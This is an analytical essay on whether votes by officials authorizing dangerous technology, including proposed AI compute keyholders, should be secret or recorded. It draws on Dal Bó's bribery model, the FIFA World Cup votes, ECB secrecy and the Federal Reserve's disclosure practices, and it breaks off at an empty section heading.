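# Secret or recorded votes for officials who authorize dangerous technology

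## What can be hidden or recorded about a vote, and who can use it

Some decisions about dangerous technology are made by vote. For example, a company may need enough members of a commission to agree before it can run a nuclear reactor. Any such body must decide what outsiders will learn about how each member voted. Citizens can use published votes to judge officials, but governments, firms and criminal groups can also use them to reward or punish those officials. Much of the evidence comes from courts and central banks, which also vote on matters that powerful people care about and have long experience of both publishing and hiding votes.

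Suppose nine officials must decide whether an operator may switch on a dangerous machine, and the rules require at least six approvals. Each official is a keyholder, meaning someone whose approval, given by vote or by cryptographic key, is one of several needed to permit an action. A rule that requires approval from at least k of n keyholders is called a k-of-n threshold, so this one is six-of-nine. Suppose also that somebody outside the group, with a great deal of money or power, wants a particular answer.

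An AI compute keyholder would be one of several people who must approve before a large cluster of AI chips can start a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Nobody holds such a post yet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed it as a speculative idea, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype.

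### Kinds of disclosure

A body makes several separate choices about how secret or open a vote is. One is what to release. It can announce only the outcome, approved or refused. It can add an unattributed count, such as 6 to 3, which shows the public how divided the keyholders were but not who voted which way. It can publish each keyholder's name with their vote, which makes it an attributed vote. It can also publish reasons, signed or unsigned.

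These options overlap, because what is disclosed about a vote can reveal what was meant to stay secret. A count of 9 to 0 shows how every member voted. After a 6 to 3 vote, if three keyholders privately tell the same lobbyist that they refused, and he believes them, he also knows how the other six voted. Unsigned reasons can also reveal who wrote them, at least on a body of nine whose members have each argued for recognizable positions throughout their careers.

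Keyholders' votes can be published the same afternoon or after a fixed number of years, which is called delayed disclosure. Delay reduces an outsider's influence over a keyholder but doesn't eliminate it, because a patient government can hold back a promotion for years until the votes are published. Delay also makes it harder for the public to hold a keyholder accountable, since she may have already left the post from which they would want her removed.

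A body can also choose who sees the votes. It can keep them from the press and still show them to a court, or to an inspector who investigates bribery. People tend to forget that fellow members may see the votes too. If nine keyholders vote by raising their hands in a closed room, each has eight colleagues who know how they voted and could sell that information.

A body can also hold both an open and a secret vote. In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule (2015) proposes combining the two in one procedure to get a second opinion from the same group. If eight keyholders approved in the open and only four in secret, that would be decent evidence that something besides the merits was influencing them. The essay comes from Jon Elster's collection *Secrecy and publicity in votes and debates*, which also has a chapter on "secret-public" voting in the advisory committees of the FDA, the American drug regulator.

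A body can also decide separately whether to hide the debate and whether to hide the vote. It can debate in private and then publish how each member voted, or debate in public and then vote by secret ballot, though the ballot hides little about a member who has argued at length against the proposal in public. Observation can also change the debate. Officials may prepare better because people are watching (the discipline effect), or they may hide doubts and follow the majority (the conformity effect).

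A third option is to hide who the members are. Outsiders who don't know the nine names can't approach the members, but the public can't question them either. The protection depends on every name staying secret for as long as somebody might want to use it.

### What nine votes cost

*Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2004) showed that nine officials can be easier to bribe than one when the outsider sees how each person voted. The argument depends on the pivotal vote, a vote that changes the outcome given how the others voted.

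Suppose each of the nine keyholders would be $1 million worse off if the action went ahead. This figure puts a dollar value on everything they dislike about the result, and a keyholder whose approval is pivotal would bring about that loss by approving. Without outside influence, all nine refuse. The outsider then privately makes each keyholder the same offer, promising to pay $100 for an approval that isn't pivotal and $1,000,100 for one that is. Each keyholder has only three possible outcomes to consider.

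- Four or fewer of the other eight approve. The action fails whatever she does, and approving earns her $100.
- Six or more of the others approve. The action goes ahead whatever she does, so she suffers the $1 million loss either way, and approving again earns her $100.
- Exactly five of the others approve. Her approval decides the matter. She loses $1 million, collects $1,000,100 and ends up $100 ahead.

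She does better by approving in every case, and so do the other eight, so all nine approve. Any one of them could have refused without changing the result, so nobody was pivotal and the outsider owes each of them $100. The outsider has spent $900 to impose $9 million in losses on the officials. A single official with sole authority would have demanded more than $1 million. The outsider could also have paid only $700, since seven approvals are enough to leave nobody pivotal.

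Even if the nine talk it over and agree to refuse, each still gains by breaking the agreement.

If the votes are hidden, the outsider learns only whether the body approved. A promise about pivotal votes is then useless, because nobody outside can tell which votes were pivotal. The outsider can still offer to pay keyholders if the body approves, but to be confident of six approvals, the outsider has to make that offer to six keyholders, at more than $1 million each. This raises the price from $900 to just over $6 million.

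Visible votes are cheap to buy only if the outsider uses the clever contract. Dal Bó finds that if the outsider offers a flat sum for each approval, visible votes cost as much as hidden ones, again just over $6 million here. In the journal version, Dal Bó (2007) names the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. An attributed record provides everything the clever contract requires.

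The effect of publishing the count without names is harder to assess. It probably gives some protection against bribery, but less than it appears to. Dal Bó reports that payments tied to the total can, in theory, also bring the price down to almost nothing, but the scheme works only if the offers are public, and it can fail if voters randomize. These conditions are a serious obstacle to rigging a general election, but a smaller one when there are only nine voters, who can all be reached by telephone. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, describes a broker who makes future bribes depend on whether the candidate's total reaches a set level, and finds that this can work as long as results for small groups are published. Publishing the count for a body of nine would meet that condition.

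The threshold also matters, because requiring all nine keyholders to approve guards against bought approvals but not bought refusals. Every approval would be pivotal, so the outsider would have to pay all nine in full. But any one keyholder could block the action, so a rival who wanted a refusal could make the clever offer to just two of them. Both would refuse, neither would be pivotal, and the rival would pay $200 in total.

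Dal Bó's result in which bribery costs the least depends on assumptions that a real body may not meet. The keyholders must believe the outsider's promises, which no court will enforce, though Dal Bó argues that an outsider who expects to deal with many committees has a reputation to protect. The keyholders must also be unable to make binding deals with one another, since a contract that fined anyone who approved could let them push the price as high as they liked. There must be only one outsider bidding. Finally, the keyholders must care about the outcome but not about how they themselves voted. Defenders of open voting have the most reason to dispute this last assumption.

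Threats work the same way, although Dal Bó's model allows only payments. Suppose the outsider threatens $1,000,100 worth of harm to any keyholder whose refusal is pivotal, and $100 worth to anyone else who refuses. The three cases have the same outcomes as before. All nine approve, so the outsider punishes nobody and spends nothing. This is coercion, a threat or punishment meant to change how an official votes, and it can succeed without leaving a payment to trace.

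Secrecy helps less against threats than against bribes. An outsider who sees only the outcome can still threaten to punish all nine members if the body refuses, and if they believe the threat and give in, the outsider pays nothing. But secrecy makes the threat harder to believe, because the outsider must be ready to punish all nine, including those who voted as they were told. A company that could ruin one member's career might not be able to ruin nine, but a government might.

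### A secret ballot that did not keep buyers away, if prosecutors are right

Secret voting may not prevent bribery, as the case of FIFA, football's world governing body, suggests. On 2 December 2010, its executive committee voted by secret ballot to have Russia host the 2018 World Cup and Qatar the 2022 one. In an indictment announced in *Three Media Executives and Sports Marketing Company Indicted in FIFA Case* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, alleged bribery over both choices. UPI (2020) reported that the accused included Ricardo Teixeira, a committee member and president of the Brazilian federation, who allegedly took bribes to vote for Qatar. Prosecutors also alleged that Jack Warner of Trinidad and Tobago received $5 million to vote for Russia.

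Those are allegations, and CNN reported both countries' denials in *Qatar and Russia deny allegations of bribery surrounding World Cup bids*. Prosecutors proved extensive wrongdoing, but not those allegations. According to Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026), they charged more than 50 people and companies, obtained guilty pleas from more than 30, and convicted three people and one corporation at two trials. The conspiracy it describes concerned broadcast and media rights. The 2023 trial of Hernan Lopez, a former Fox executive, and the marketing company Full Play did not test the claims about the 2010 votes either, because, as China Daily noted when the indictment appeared, those claims did not involve the newly charged defendants.

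Even the proved part has since shrunk, because in May 2026 a judge dismissed the case against Lopez and Full Play after the Justice Department no longer wanted to pursue it. The department said that the prosecution did not fit the administration's priorities and that it was not seeking to undo other convictions, according to Scannell's *Judge dismisses bribery case involving FIFA* (2026). Two months later a judge in Trinidad permanently halted Warner's extradition to the United States, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Trinidad court permanently stops Jack Warner's extradition case* (2026). Unless a higher court reverses that order, an American jury will probably never hear the accusation about the vote for Russia.

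Even if the accusations are true, they do not refute Dal Bó, who claims that secrecy raises the price of a vote, not that it prevents the sale. A payment of $5 million for one vote looks much more like the full price than a token, and a bidder who wants a World Cup badly enough can pay the full price several times over. But the case would weaken the hope that hiding votes is enough to prevent bribery when the prize is big. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside the committee could look at a list of votes in 2010 and ask about the odd ones.

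In June 2018 FIFA's Congress of national associations, instead of its executive committee, chose the 2026 World Cup host. Canada, Mexico and the United States won 134 of the 200 votes, Morocco won 65, and one went to neither bid (FIFA, 2018). FIFA also revealed how each country had voted. MPR News, in *U.S., Mexico and Canada win bid to host 2026 World Cup* (2018), presented this disclosure as a response to years of scandal. Warshaw, in *US-Mexico-Canada ecstatic as United bid wins 66% of World Cup 2026 vote*, called the vote the first open World Cup ballot of the modern era. Because FIFA enlarged the electorate and made the votes public at the same time, even a perfectly clean vote in 2018 would not show which change was responsible. By Dal Bó's reasoning, 200 visible votes are cheap to buy unless the voters have something to fear from being seen.

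### The case for a public record

The accountability case for recorded votes rests mainly on being able to see how each official voted. Most simply, this lets the people who appoint officials remove the ones who voted badly. If nine keyholders approve something disastrous by 6 to 3 and nobody knows how each one voted, the people who appoint them can only keep all nine or dismiss all nine. If the votes are recorded by name, they can dismiss just the six who approved it. Dal Bó argues that open voting should gradually fill the body with honest people, because honest members stay and corrupt ones go, whereas secret voting keeps returning the same mixture.

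The prospect of removal also deters corruption. Suppose that a keyholder who visibly approves loses a post worth $500,000 to her. The outsider must now compensate seven keyholders for that loss, even though none is pivotal, which raises the total bribe from $700 to $3.5 million. Secrecy still deters more in this example. If the appointers respond to a bad approval by dismissing everyone, the outsider has to cover both the $1 million stake in the outcome and the $500,000 post for six people, or $9 million. In the three-member committee that Dal Bó analyses, open voting becomes as expensive to corrupt as secret voting once the post is worth twice as much to a member as the outcome. The same reasoning applied to a rule requiring six of nine votes gives a multiple of six, and few part-time officials value their seat that highly.

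All of this assumes that secret votes stay secret. Dal Bó says in a footnote that if the outsider can learn the votes through a spy, publishing them is strictly better, because the public then knows as much as the briber does. The worst arrangement is therefore a secret ballot whose votes leak to the outsider, who pays the $700 price while the appointers cannot tell whom to remove. A keyholder can deliberately leak her own vote if she has a receipt, meaning evidence that proves to someone else how she voted.

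Recording names with votes also helps investigators. If an unexplained payment turns up in a keyholder's account, an inspector with access to the votes can check what it may have bought. The public does not need to see the votes for this.

To learn from an accident, people need to know who foresaw it and why, so the record should include reasons as well as names. A keyholder who refused the three projects that later went wrong may have excellent judgement, or she may refuse everything. Telling which is true requires a long record of votes attributed to her by name. People can usually wait some years to use the record this way, provided that somebody kept it.

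The last argument for publishing individual votes does not depend on whether publication improves decisions. A family living beside a reactor bears a risk that particular people chose to impose on it, and it has a claim to know who they were. Ferejohn (2015), in *Secrecy Votes and Secret Talk*, gives the democratic version of this argument, which is that citizens mostly govern through representatives who are in some way responsible to them, and that these representatives use votes to impose laws in the citizens' name. One reply is that a keyholder chosen for technical expertise represents nobody, and that the body can answer for its decisions collectively, through published reasons and a chair who faces questions. The strength of this reply depends on whether responsibility for a vote belongs to the person or to the institution. For a decision that could kill people, the case for personal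 responsibility has considerable force, and a good explanation from the institution does not fully answer it, though disclosing individual votes after a delay partly does.

Accountability can also encourage harmful votes. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed, and the second condition is harder to meet. A public that misunderstands the technology may reward harmful votes, which makes it easier for an outsider to obtain them. A rich enough outsider can also buy the constituents instead of the official. A government, for example, might promise them public works so that they no longer mind how she votes. The problem is worse under national pressure, when the state that appointed a keyholder pushes her to vote for its own interest, because that state also reads her voting record and decides whether she keeps her job.

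## The European Central Bank: votes kept from the public

The European Central Bank (ECB) keeps its votes from the public mainly to protect its rate-setters from pressure by their national governments. It sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, and national governments appointed most of the people who decide those rates. A rate that suits one country can deepen a recession in another, so each government has a reason to care how its appointee votes.

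### Who sits on the Governing Council

The Governing Council, which sets the rates, has 27 members. Six of them form the Executive Board, which runs the ECB and includes its president, Christine Lagarde. European leaders jointly choose these six, who can serve only one term. The other 21 are the governors of the national central banks. Their own countries appoint and can reappoint them.

Each month, some governors cannot vote. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) describes the rotation since Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. The rules cap the number of votes at 21, and the Executive Board always holds six. The governors of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four votes, so one of them goes without each month. The other 16 governors share 11 votes, which leaves five without one. (The paper gives the number as four, but 16 minus 11 is five,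 and the attendance list for April 2026 also shows five.) Governors without a vote still attend, receive the documents and can speak.

The Council usually decides by consensus. In January 2015 Mario Draghi, then the president, said this meant that everyone either agreed or did not object, so a governor who dislikes a decision can still be part of the consensus. When the Council holds a formal vote on monetary policy, a simple majority wins.

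The ECB does not publish its formal votes, so outsiders cannot count them. The closest substitute is *The evolution of the ECB governing council's decision-making* (2019), in which researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, sorted 330 decisions from December 1998 to June 2019 into unanimous, consensual and majority ones. They relied mostly on what the ECB's presidents told journalists. They found only one majority decision before the financial crisis, in June 2006, when some members wanted to raise rates by half a point instead of a quarter. They found 18 under Draghi, who took over in 2011. Majority decisions made up about 15% of all decisions in his time, but 56% of those that changed interest rates.

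These figures may miss some disagreements, since a president can decline to answer. The researchers could establish how the Council had decided on only two of 17 changes to the rules on what banks may pledge as security for ECB loans. The Council may also have reached a majority decision without a formal vote, because a president can tell who objects by listening.

### The law on instructions and secrecy

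Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids Council members to seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The ban is hard to enforce, because a governor whose term ends next year may already know what the finance minister wants and vote that way to be reappointed, without receiving any instruction.

Article 10.4 of the ECB's Statute makes the proceedings of the Council's meetings confidential but allows the Council to publish the outcome. Unless the Council decides otherwise, the ECB's rules on access to documents let this confidentiality last for up to 30 years, by which time a governor will almost certainly have left office.

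The leading case on this secrecy is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ECB v Espirito Santo Financial (Portugal)* (2019). It began with the collapse of Banco Espírito Santo, a Portuguese bank. On 28 July 2014 the Governing Council capped the bank's credit from the euro area's central banks, and four days later it cut off that credit and demanded repayment. One of the bank's main shareholders asked for the documents on these decisions. The ECB released parts of them but blacked out several items, including the amount of the July cap.

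The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, agreed with the shareholder on that point. It held that the ECB should have explained how revealing the amount would actually harm the public interest in confidential proceedings. The Court of Justice reversed this ruling in December 2019. It reasoned that the Statute gives the Governing Council alone the power to publish the outcome of its deliberations, so the ECB official who handles requests must refuse unless the Council has already decided to publish. The ECB can refuse by citing the confidentiality rule, without showing that disclosure would do any harm.

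The case concerned a sum of money, but a citizen who asked how a governor voted would presumably get the same answer. The Council could still choose to publish votes. Angeloni (2020), in *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed?*, reads the Statute as neither requiring nor prohibiting the publication of individual positions. On that reading, the Council's members decide whether to keep the secrecy that protects them.

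Some lawyers think the secrecy goes too far, at least outside monetary policy. The ECB also supervises banks, and Van Cleynenbreugel (2021) argues that confidentiality in that work is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the EU treaty's article on openness. He notes that national bank supervisors, among others, do not share the ECB's preference for confidentiality.

### What the published accounts reveal

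Since 2015 the ECB has published an account of each monetary policy meeting a few weeks later. The account summarizes the arguments but names only the Board members who introduce the discussion.

The ECB's account of its meeting on 29 and 30 April 2026 is a good example, because the decision was difficult. War in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up oil prices, and euro-area inflation had reached 3.0%, against a target of 2%. The Council could raise rates to stop inflation spreading, at the risk of hurting an already weakening economy, or wait for better information in June.

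All members agreed to leave rates unchanged. But according to the account, "a number of members" called the decision close and would not have opposed a rise if somebody had proposed it. They thought the ECB's adverse scenario from March was becoming more likely, and they saw signs in several surveys that people were starting to expect higher inflation. They accepted the delay because they saw no acute urgency, provided that the Council stressed its firm commitment to the inflation target.

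A reader therefore learns that the Council was divided, and why, but not whether four members or twelve leaned towards a rise, or whether those members had a vote that month. Everyone agreed to the formal decision, so each member's position on it is known. The bank ING (2026), in its analysis of the press conference, reported that Lagarde had called the decision unanimous the same day and had mentioned a debate about a rise. The ECB kept secret which governors had been ready to raise rates, and a government with heavy debts would most like to know whether its own governor was among them.

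### The argument over publishing names

The dispute is almost as old as the bank. Willem Buiter first made his case in *Alice in Euroland*, a London speech given two weeks before the euro began (Buiter 1998). He was then a Cambridge professor and a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which published its members' votes. In the longer version of the speech, he called legitimacy the ECB's "Achilles heel" (Buiter 1999). His proposals included publishing the Council's minutes, its inflation forecast and the individual voting records, which he thought the Council could do overnight without changing the treaty.

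Otmar Issing, the ECB's chief economist, replied in June 1999 in *The Eurosystem* (Issing 1999). According to the publisher's description, he argued that policy-makers must filter and organize information within a coherent frame of reasoning. A 1999 press report held by European Sources Online described him as horrified by the idea of publishing votes and convinced that disagreements should be kept quiet.

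Wim Duisenberg, the ECB's first president, warned in 2003 that if outsiders could identify how members of the Governing Council voted, governments or parliaments would press them to vote differently "for purely national reasons", as Bruegel recounts. A year earlier, he had said that each member would defend the Council's decisions "as if he had been 100% enthusiastic" about them.

The next serious challenge came from inside the bank in 2013, when Jörg Asmussen, a German member of the Executive Board, called for minutes that showed who had voted for what and why. He told critics not to overestimate the risk of pressure on national governors, because anyone who takes such a post should be able to withstand it, according to the Irish Examiner's *ECB minutes should include members’ votes*. Issing, who had left the ECB by then, called the idea "absurd" and predicted an endless debate that would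 endanger the bank's reputation, according to Central Banking's *Issing brands calls for detailed ECB minutes disclosure ‘absurd'*. Asmussen's reply to his critics was a little easy for him to make, since his term was not renewable and he had less to lose from publication than a governor hoping for a second term. The accounts that the bank began publishing in 2015 gave the reasons for decisions without naming who had voted for what.

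In 2019 Ignazio Visco, the governor of the Bank of Italy, proposed that the Council vote on important decisions and announce the results. Eichengreen makes the fullest case for this proposal in *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*. He argues that members who must announce their votes feel pressure to explain them, and that investors can learn from the votes where policy may go next. He thinks people who fear that governors would vote along national lines underestimate Europe's central bankers, who have made mistakes but have not shown themselves ready to bend to public opinion to keep their jobs. He adds that a governor who merely obeys her government will not persuade her colleagues and will be isolated and outvoted.

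The first of these replies is hard to test while the votes stay secret, because governors who gave in to pressure would leave no record of it. The second is stronger when one governor is under pressure than when many are, because if ten governments want low rates for similar reasons, their ten governors will not be isolated.

The governors were less confident than Eichengreen. In April 2024 Isabel Schnabel, another German member of the Executive Board, suggested that the ECB publish its members' interest rate forecasts without names, as the US Federal Reserve does. Reuters asked 13 of the 20 national governors about the idea, and the Cyprus Mail carried the results. Nearly all thought it would endanger their independence. They expected politicians to work out which forecast belonged to their own country's governor and press that governor to match the country's goals. A few saw some merit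 in the idea, and one source suggested grouping the forecasts to hide individual views.

This evidence isn't neutral, because the governors benefit from secrecy and have an interest in calling it necessary. But it was unflattering for them to admit that they or their colleagues might be open to pressure. They were also talking about anonymous forecasts, which reveal less than a named vote.

### Gersbach and Hahn's model

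*Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union* (2009), by the economists Hans Gersbach and Volker Hahn, turns Duisenberg's worry into a formal argument. In its model, national politicians appoint the members of a committee that sets one policy for several countries. Nonpartisan members want what is best for the whole union, but they also want to keep their jobs, and their governments decide whether they do.

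A much simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how publishing votes changes such a member's vote. Suppose a governor believes the union needs a rate rise, but her government faces a recession at home and wants rates left alone.

- If the Council wrongly leaves rates alone, she minds as much as she would mind losing €300,000.
- There is one chance in ten that her vote is pivotal, so voting against the rise costs her €30,000 on average.
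- A second term is worth €1 million to her. If her government blames her for a rise, her chance of getting that term falls by 20 percentage points, a loss of €200,000.

If votes are published, her government blames her for voting for the rise, whether or not it passes. She compares €200,000 with €30,000 and votes as her government wants.

When votes are secret, the government sees only whether rates rose, so it can blame the council member only for the result. Her vote changes that result one time in ten, which reduces the expected damage to her career from voting for the rise to €20,000. Voting against it would lose her €30,000 on average, so she votes for it.

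In symbols, let *p* be the chance that her vote is pivotal, *c* her loss from a wrong decision, *q* the fall in her chance of reappointment when her government blames her, and *R* the value of a second term. With published votes, she follows her government if *qR* > *pc*. With secret votes, she does so only if *pqR* > *pc*, or *qR* > *c*. On a committee with 21 votes, *p* is usually small, so the first condition is much easier to meet.

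Secrecy stops working if the job is valuable enough. If the second term were worth €2 million to the governor, *qR* would be €400,000, and she would follow her government even in secret. The formal model has a similar limit. An earlier version of Gersbach and Hahn's *Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union* found that secrecy gives the best result only when members don't value office too highly, and it rejected publication only in that case. The 2009 article rejects publication however highly members value office, and also when governments lose something by replacing a governor.

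In a summary for general readers, Gersbach and Hahn argue that if governors vote in their own countries' interests, interest rates respond more to regional shocks and demands, and the ECB becomes worse at keeping prices stable. In reply to the accountability argument, they say that publishing votes would make each governor more accountable to her national government but make the ECB less able to serve the citizens of the euro area as a whole.

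The result depends on who decides whether members are reappointed. Gersbach and Hahn (2004), in *Voting Transparency, Conflicting Interests, and the Appointment of Central Bankers*, had found that publishing votes can help when a single government appoints the central bank's council. Members whose views differ from the public's may vote in the public interest to improve their chances of a second term, and the government can gradually appoint a council that shares the public's preferences. The governor in the example would behave the same way if a European body decided on her second term. If that body also wanted the rate rise, it would reward her for supporting it, so a published vote would give her one more reason to do so.

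For this reason, Gersbach and Hahn would reconsider publication if European institutions appointed every member. Their other remedy is a long, non-renewable term, which makes *R* zero in the example. A government could still offer other favours, since, as they note, a former Executive Board member can go on to head a national central bank.

The model shows that published votes can do harm when national governments control reappointment and their interests conflict, but it does not measure how much pressure governments apply. If they rarely punish a governor over interest rates, *q* is close to zero and publication would do little damage.

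### Changing who appoints the governors

Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, thinks the argument about votes is really about appointments. National governors cast most of the votes on the euro's interest rates, but no European institution has a say in choosing them or holds them accountable afterwards. He contrasts this with the Federal Reserve, where the presidents of the regional banks cast only five of the 12 votes and the Board of Governors in Washington must approve their appointments. Angeloni wants European institutions to take part in choosing the governors, and he advises politicians who demand more transparency to be ready to accept that change.

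Joint appointment is a better remedy than secrecy if governments will accept it, because it deals with the source of the pressure and would make it safer to publish votes. But it can still involve national bargaining. Positive Money, a campaign group, complains that governments already negotiate Executive Board seats behind closed doors, with only a limited role for the European Parliament. A Board member who owes her seat to her country's lobbying may feel some loyalty to that country, even if nobody can reappoint her.

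### Whether governors vote nationally anyway

Secrecy may not have kept national interests out of the Council. *Behind closed doors* (Hayo and Méon, 2013), the most detailed attempt to find out, tried to infer from the ECB's interest rates how its members had decided them. It used the Taylor rule, a formula that predicts a central bank's interest rate from inflation and how far output is above or below normal.

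First they took estimates of how each country's central bank had responded to these conditions before the euro. They averaged these with Taylor's original formula and applied the result to the country's economy from 1999 to 2006 to get the rate that each country would probably have chosen for itself. Then they combined these national rates in different ways, as if the Council had voted, bargained, sought consensus or followed its president. In some versions the Executive Board cared about the whole euro area, and in others its members favoured their home countries too. That made 14 scenarios, including one in which everybody cared only about the euro area. Finally they compared each scenario with the actual overnight interest rate between banks.

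The scenario that best matched the actual rate was one in which all members wanted what suited their own countries and bargained, with larger economies carrying more weight. Its error, by a standard measure, was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points for the scenario in which all members served the euro area. It also accounted for 78% of the variation in the actual rate, compared with 25% for the euro-area scenario.

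These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem against the ECB's claim that its members serve the whole euro area. On the same measure of error, four of the other 13 scenarios did worse than the one in which everybody served the euro area, and all four assumed that every decision-maker put his own country first. Hayo and Méon also say that a policy-maker who wanted the best for the euro area would average the national rates by size of economy. Their best-performing scenario does this too, but counts the Executive Board members' home countries a second time. A Council that served only the euro area could therefore have set rather similar rates. Hayo and Méon also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish hard bargaining from members persuading one another.

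Other researchers have found signs of national influence but disagree about whom it favours. In Hayo and Méon's survey of earlier work, some studies conclude that the ECB gave extra weight to large countries, especially France and Germany, while Sturm and Wollmershäuser (2008) found extra weight for small ones. According to the Cyprus Mail, a 2021 paper by Friedrich Heinemann and Jan Kemper found that ECB policy-makers who favour low rates tend to come from countries with high public debt, and that this pattern was stronger among national governors than on the Executive Board. This fits Gersbach and Hahn's argument, since only the governors depend on a national government for a second term. It also has an innocent explanation, because an economist who has spent a career in Rome may sincerely see the euro area differently from one who has spent it in Frankfurt.

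The lack of published votes limits all of this research. Scholars of the Federal Reserve can compare named votes with economic conditions in each member's region, and have found that regional unemployment helps to predict how members vote. Scholars of the ECB have only the final interest rate, which many combinations of votes could produce. Hayo and Méon calculate that if each of the 18 members then on the Council could be either national or European in outlook, there would be 262,144 combinations to test. Even a complete list of past votes would not settle whether publication is harmful, because it would show only how governors vote when they expect secrecy.

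### Leaks and rival statements

Secrecy has not stopped members from telling the public that they disagree. As Draghi's presidency ended in 2019, fierce criticism came from inside the system, and one national central bank published its dissent on its own website. Angeloni attributes such embarrassing episodes partly to the lack of a formal way to record disagreement. Eichengreen complains that when the president announces a consensus and a member then contradicts it, everyone looks silly, and the public gets partial and conflicting information about members' views.

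Draghi sometimes encouraged the guessing. Hayo and Méon quote a September 2012 press conference at which he revealed that there had been one dissenting view on a decision but refused to say whose it was, telling the journalist, "It is up to you to guess."

Some former officials believe publishing votes would reduce leaks and conflicting statements, according to Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members’ votes?*. Others reply that anonymity lets governors speak freely in meetings and helps them reach consensus.

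Voluntary statements also weaken the protection that secrecy is supposed to give. A governor who opposed an unpopular decision can say so and win credit at home. If she always does this, a later governor's silence may lead their government to infer that the later governor supported the decision. That silence is still weaker evidence than a published vote, and the later governor can attribute it to the confidentiality rule, but secrecy protects governors best when their colleagues keep quiet too.

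People other than the members also have to keep quiet. The attendance list for the April 2026 meeting names more than 50 people, including ECB staff, people who accompanied the members and one European commissioner. A determined government could therefore ask many people about its own governor. If one of them talks, the government learns what she said, but the public still does not.

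## The Federal Reserve: named votes at once, transcripts after five years

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), names its dissenters in a statement on the afternoon of the decision, so a politician who dislikes a vote can immediately find out who cast it. The ECB keeps that information to itself. The Fed withholds only the transcripts, which record the discussion almost word for word, for five years.

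### What the Fed publishes, and when

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year and has 19 seats, seven for the governors in Washington and 12 for the heads of the regional Reserve Banks. The US president nominates the governors, and the Senate confirms them. Each regional bank's directors appoint its head with the governors' approval. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote: the governors, the head of the New York bank, and four of the other 11 regional heads in rotation.

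The meeting of 29 April 2026, Jerome Powell's last as chair, shows how much the public learns on the day of a vote. The Committee voted eight to four to leave its interest rate between 3.5% and 3.75%, and the statement from the Federal Reserve (2026) named all 12 voters. Stephen Miran, a governor, wanted a quarter-point cut. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who head the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas banks, supported the rate but objected to wording that hinted at a future cut. According to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026), the last FOMC meeting with four dissents was in October 1992.

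The format changed under Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May. The Federal Reserve's 29 July statement opens with the count, 9 to 3, and names only the three who voted against. Anyone who knows the 12 voters can still work out which nine voted in favour.

The minutes usually follow three weeks later, according to a notice with the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, January 27–28, 2026* (2026). The transcripts come last, and the Fed did not originally intend anyone outside to read them.

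### How Congress found the transcripts

Fed staff began taping meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). They transcribed each tape and recorded over it once the minutes were out. Committee members believed this left no record of their exact words, but the staff had kept a copy of every transcript.

In 1993 Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to be more open. The House Banking Committee held two hearings on the subject that October. Most FOMC members learned about the typescripts in a conference call on 15 October, while the Fed was preparing for the second hearing. Four had found out earlier in the year.

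Alan Greenspan, then the chair, was at first evasive with the congressmen. He argued that members needed to test half-formed ideas on one another, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they expected publication. The pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to future meetings in February 1995, though members had assumed since November 1993 that those transcripts would be released too.

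### Theories of the observed expert

Economists usually explain the effects of publication through career concerns. An expert wants outsiders to think she is good at her job, either because a good reputation leads to better positions or because she enjoys having one. Publication changes what she must do to earn that reputation.

The discipline effect comes from a model by Bengt Holmström (1999). Outsiders change their opinion of an expert more after one performance if they see it clearly and know little about her already. In the simplest case, they give the new evidence a weight of *s*/(*k* + *s*), where *s* is the clarity of that evidence and *k* is the strength of their existing knowledge. A higher weight gives her more reason to prepare.

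Suppose *s* is 1. A newcomer with a *k* of 1 has a weight of 0.5, and a veteran with a *k* of 9 has a weight of 0.1. If publication doubles *s*, the newcomer's weight rises to 0.67 and the veteran's to 0.18. Both should prepare more, but the newcomer's incentive has grown about twice as much. (The order can reverse for a complete unknown, since outsiders already judge her almost entirely on what they see next, but complete unknowns rarely join the FOMC.)

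The conformity effect comes from fear of being the only person who is wrong. An expert unsure of her own ability can avoid that by agreeing with everyone else. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, gave a more concrete version, in which a young regional bank president with "a family to feed" is more moderate in opposing the governors.

Visser and Swank (2007) applied this reasoning to committees and found that publication increases the pressure to agree when members do not know how able they are. Levy (2007) found that members who do know may take contrary positions to look clever, and do so more often when outsiders can see those positions. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether an observed committee will hide its disagreements or exaggerate them.

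Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing an action and observing its consequences. Suppose most economists favour a rate rise, but a member has heard from companies in her region that orders are collapsing. If outsiders will judge her only by what happens to the economy, she should use what she knows and oppose the rise. If they can also see how she votes, she may do better by supporting it, because they expect a competent member to do so. Letting outsiders see the action can therefore make the decision worse, even though it gives them more information.

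The Fed publishes members' votes the same day, before anyone knows the consequences. Releasing transcripts after five years is less likely to encourage conformity, because by then readers know roughly how the economy turned out and can recognize when an odd remark was a good one. They can also find confident remarks that turned out to be foolish, so members still have some incentive to play safe.

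### What changed in the meetings

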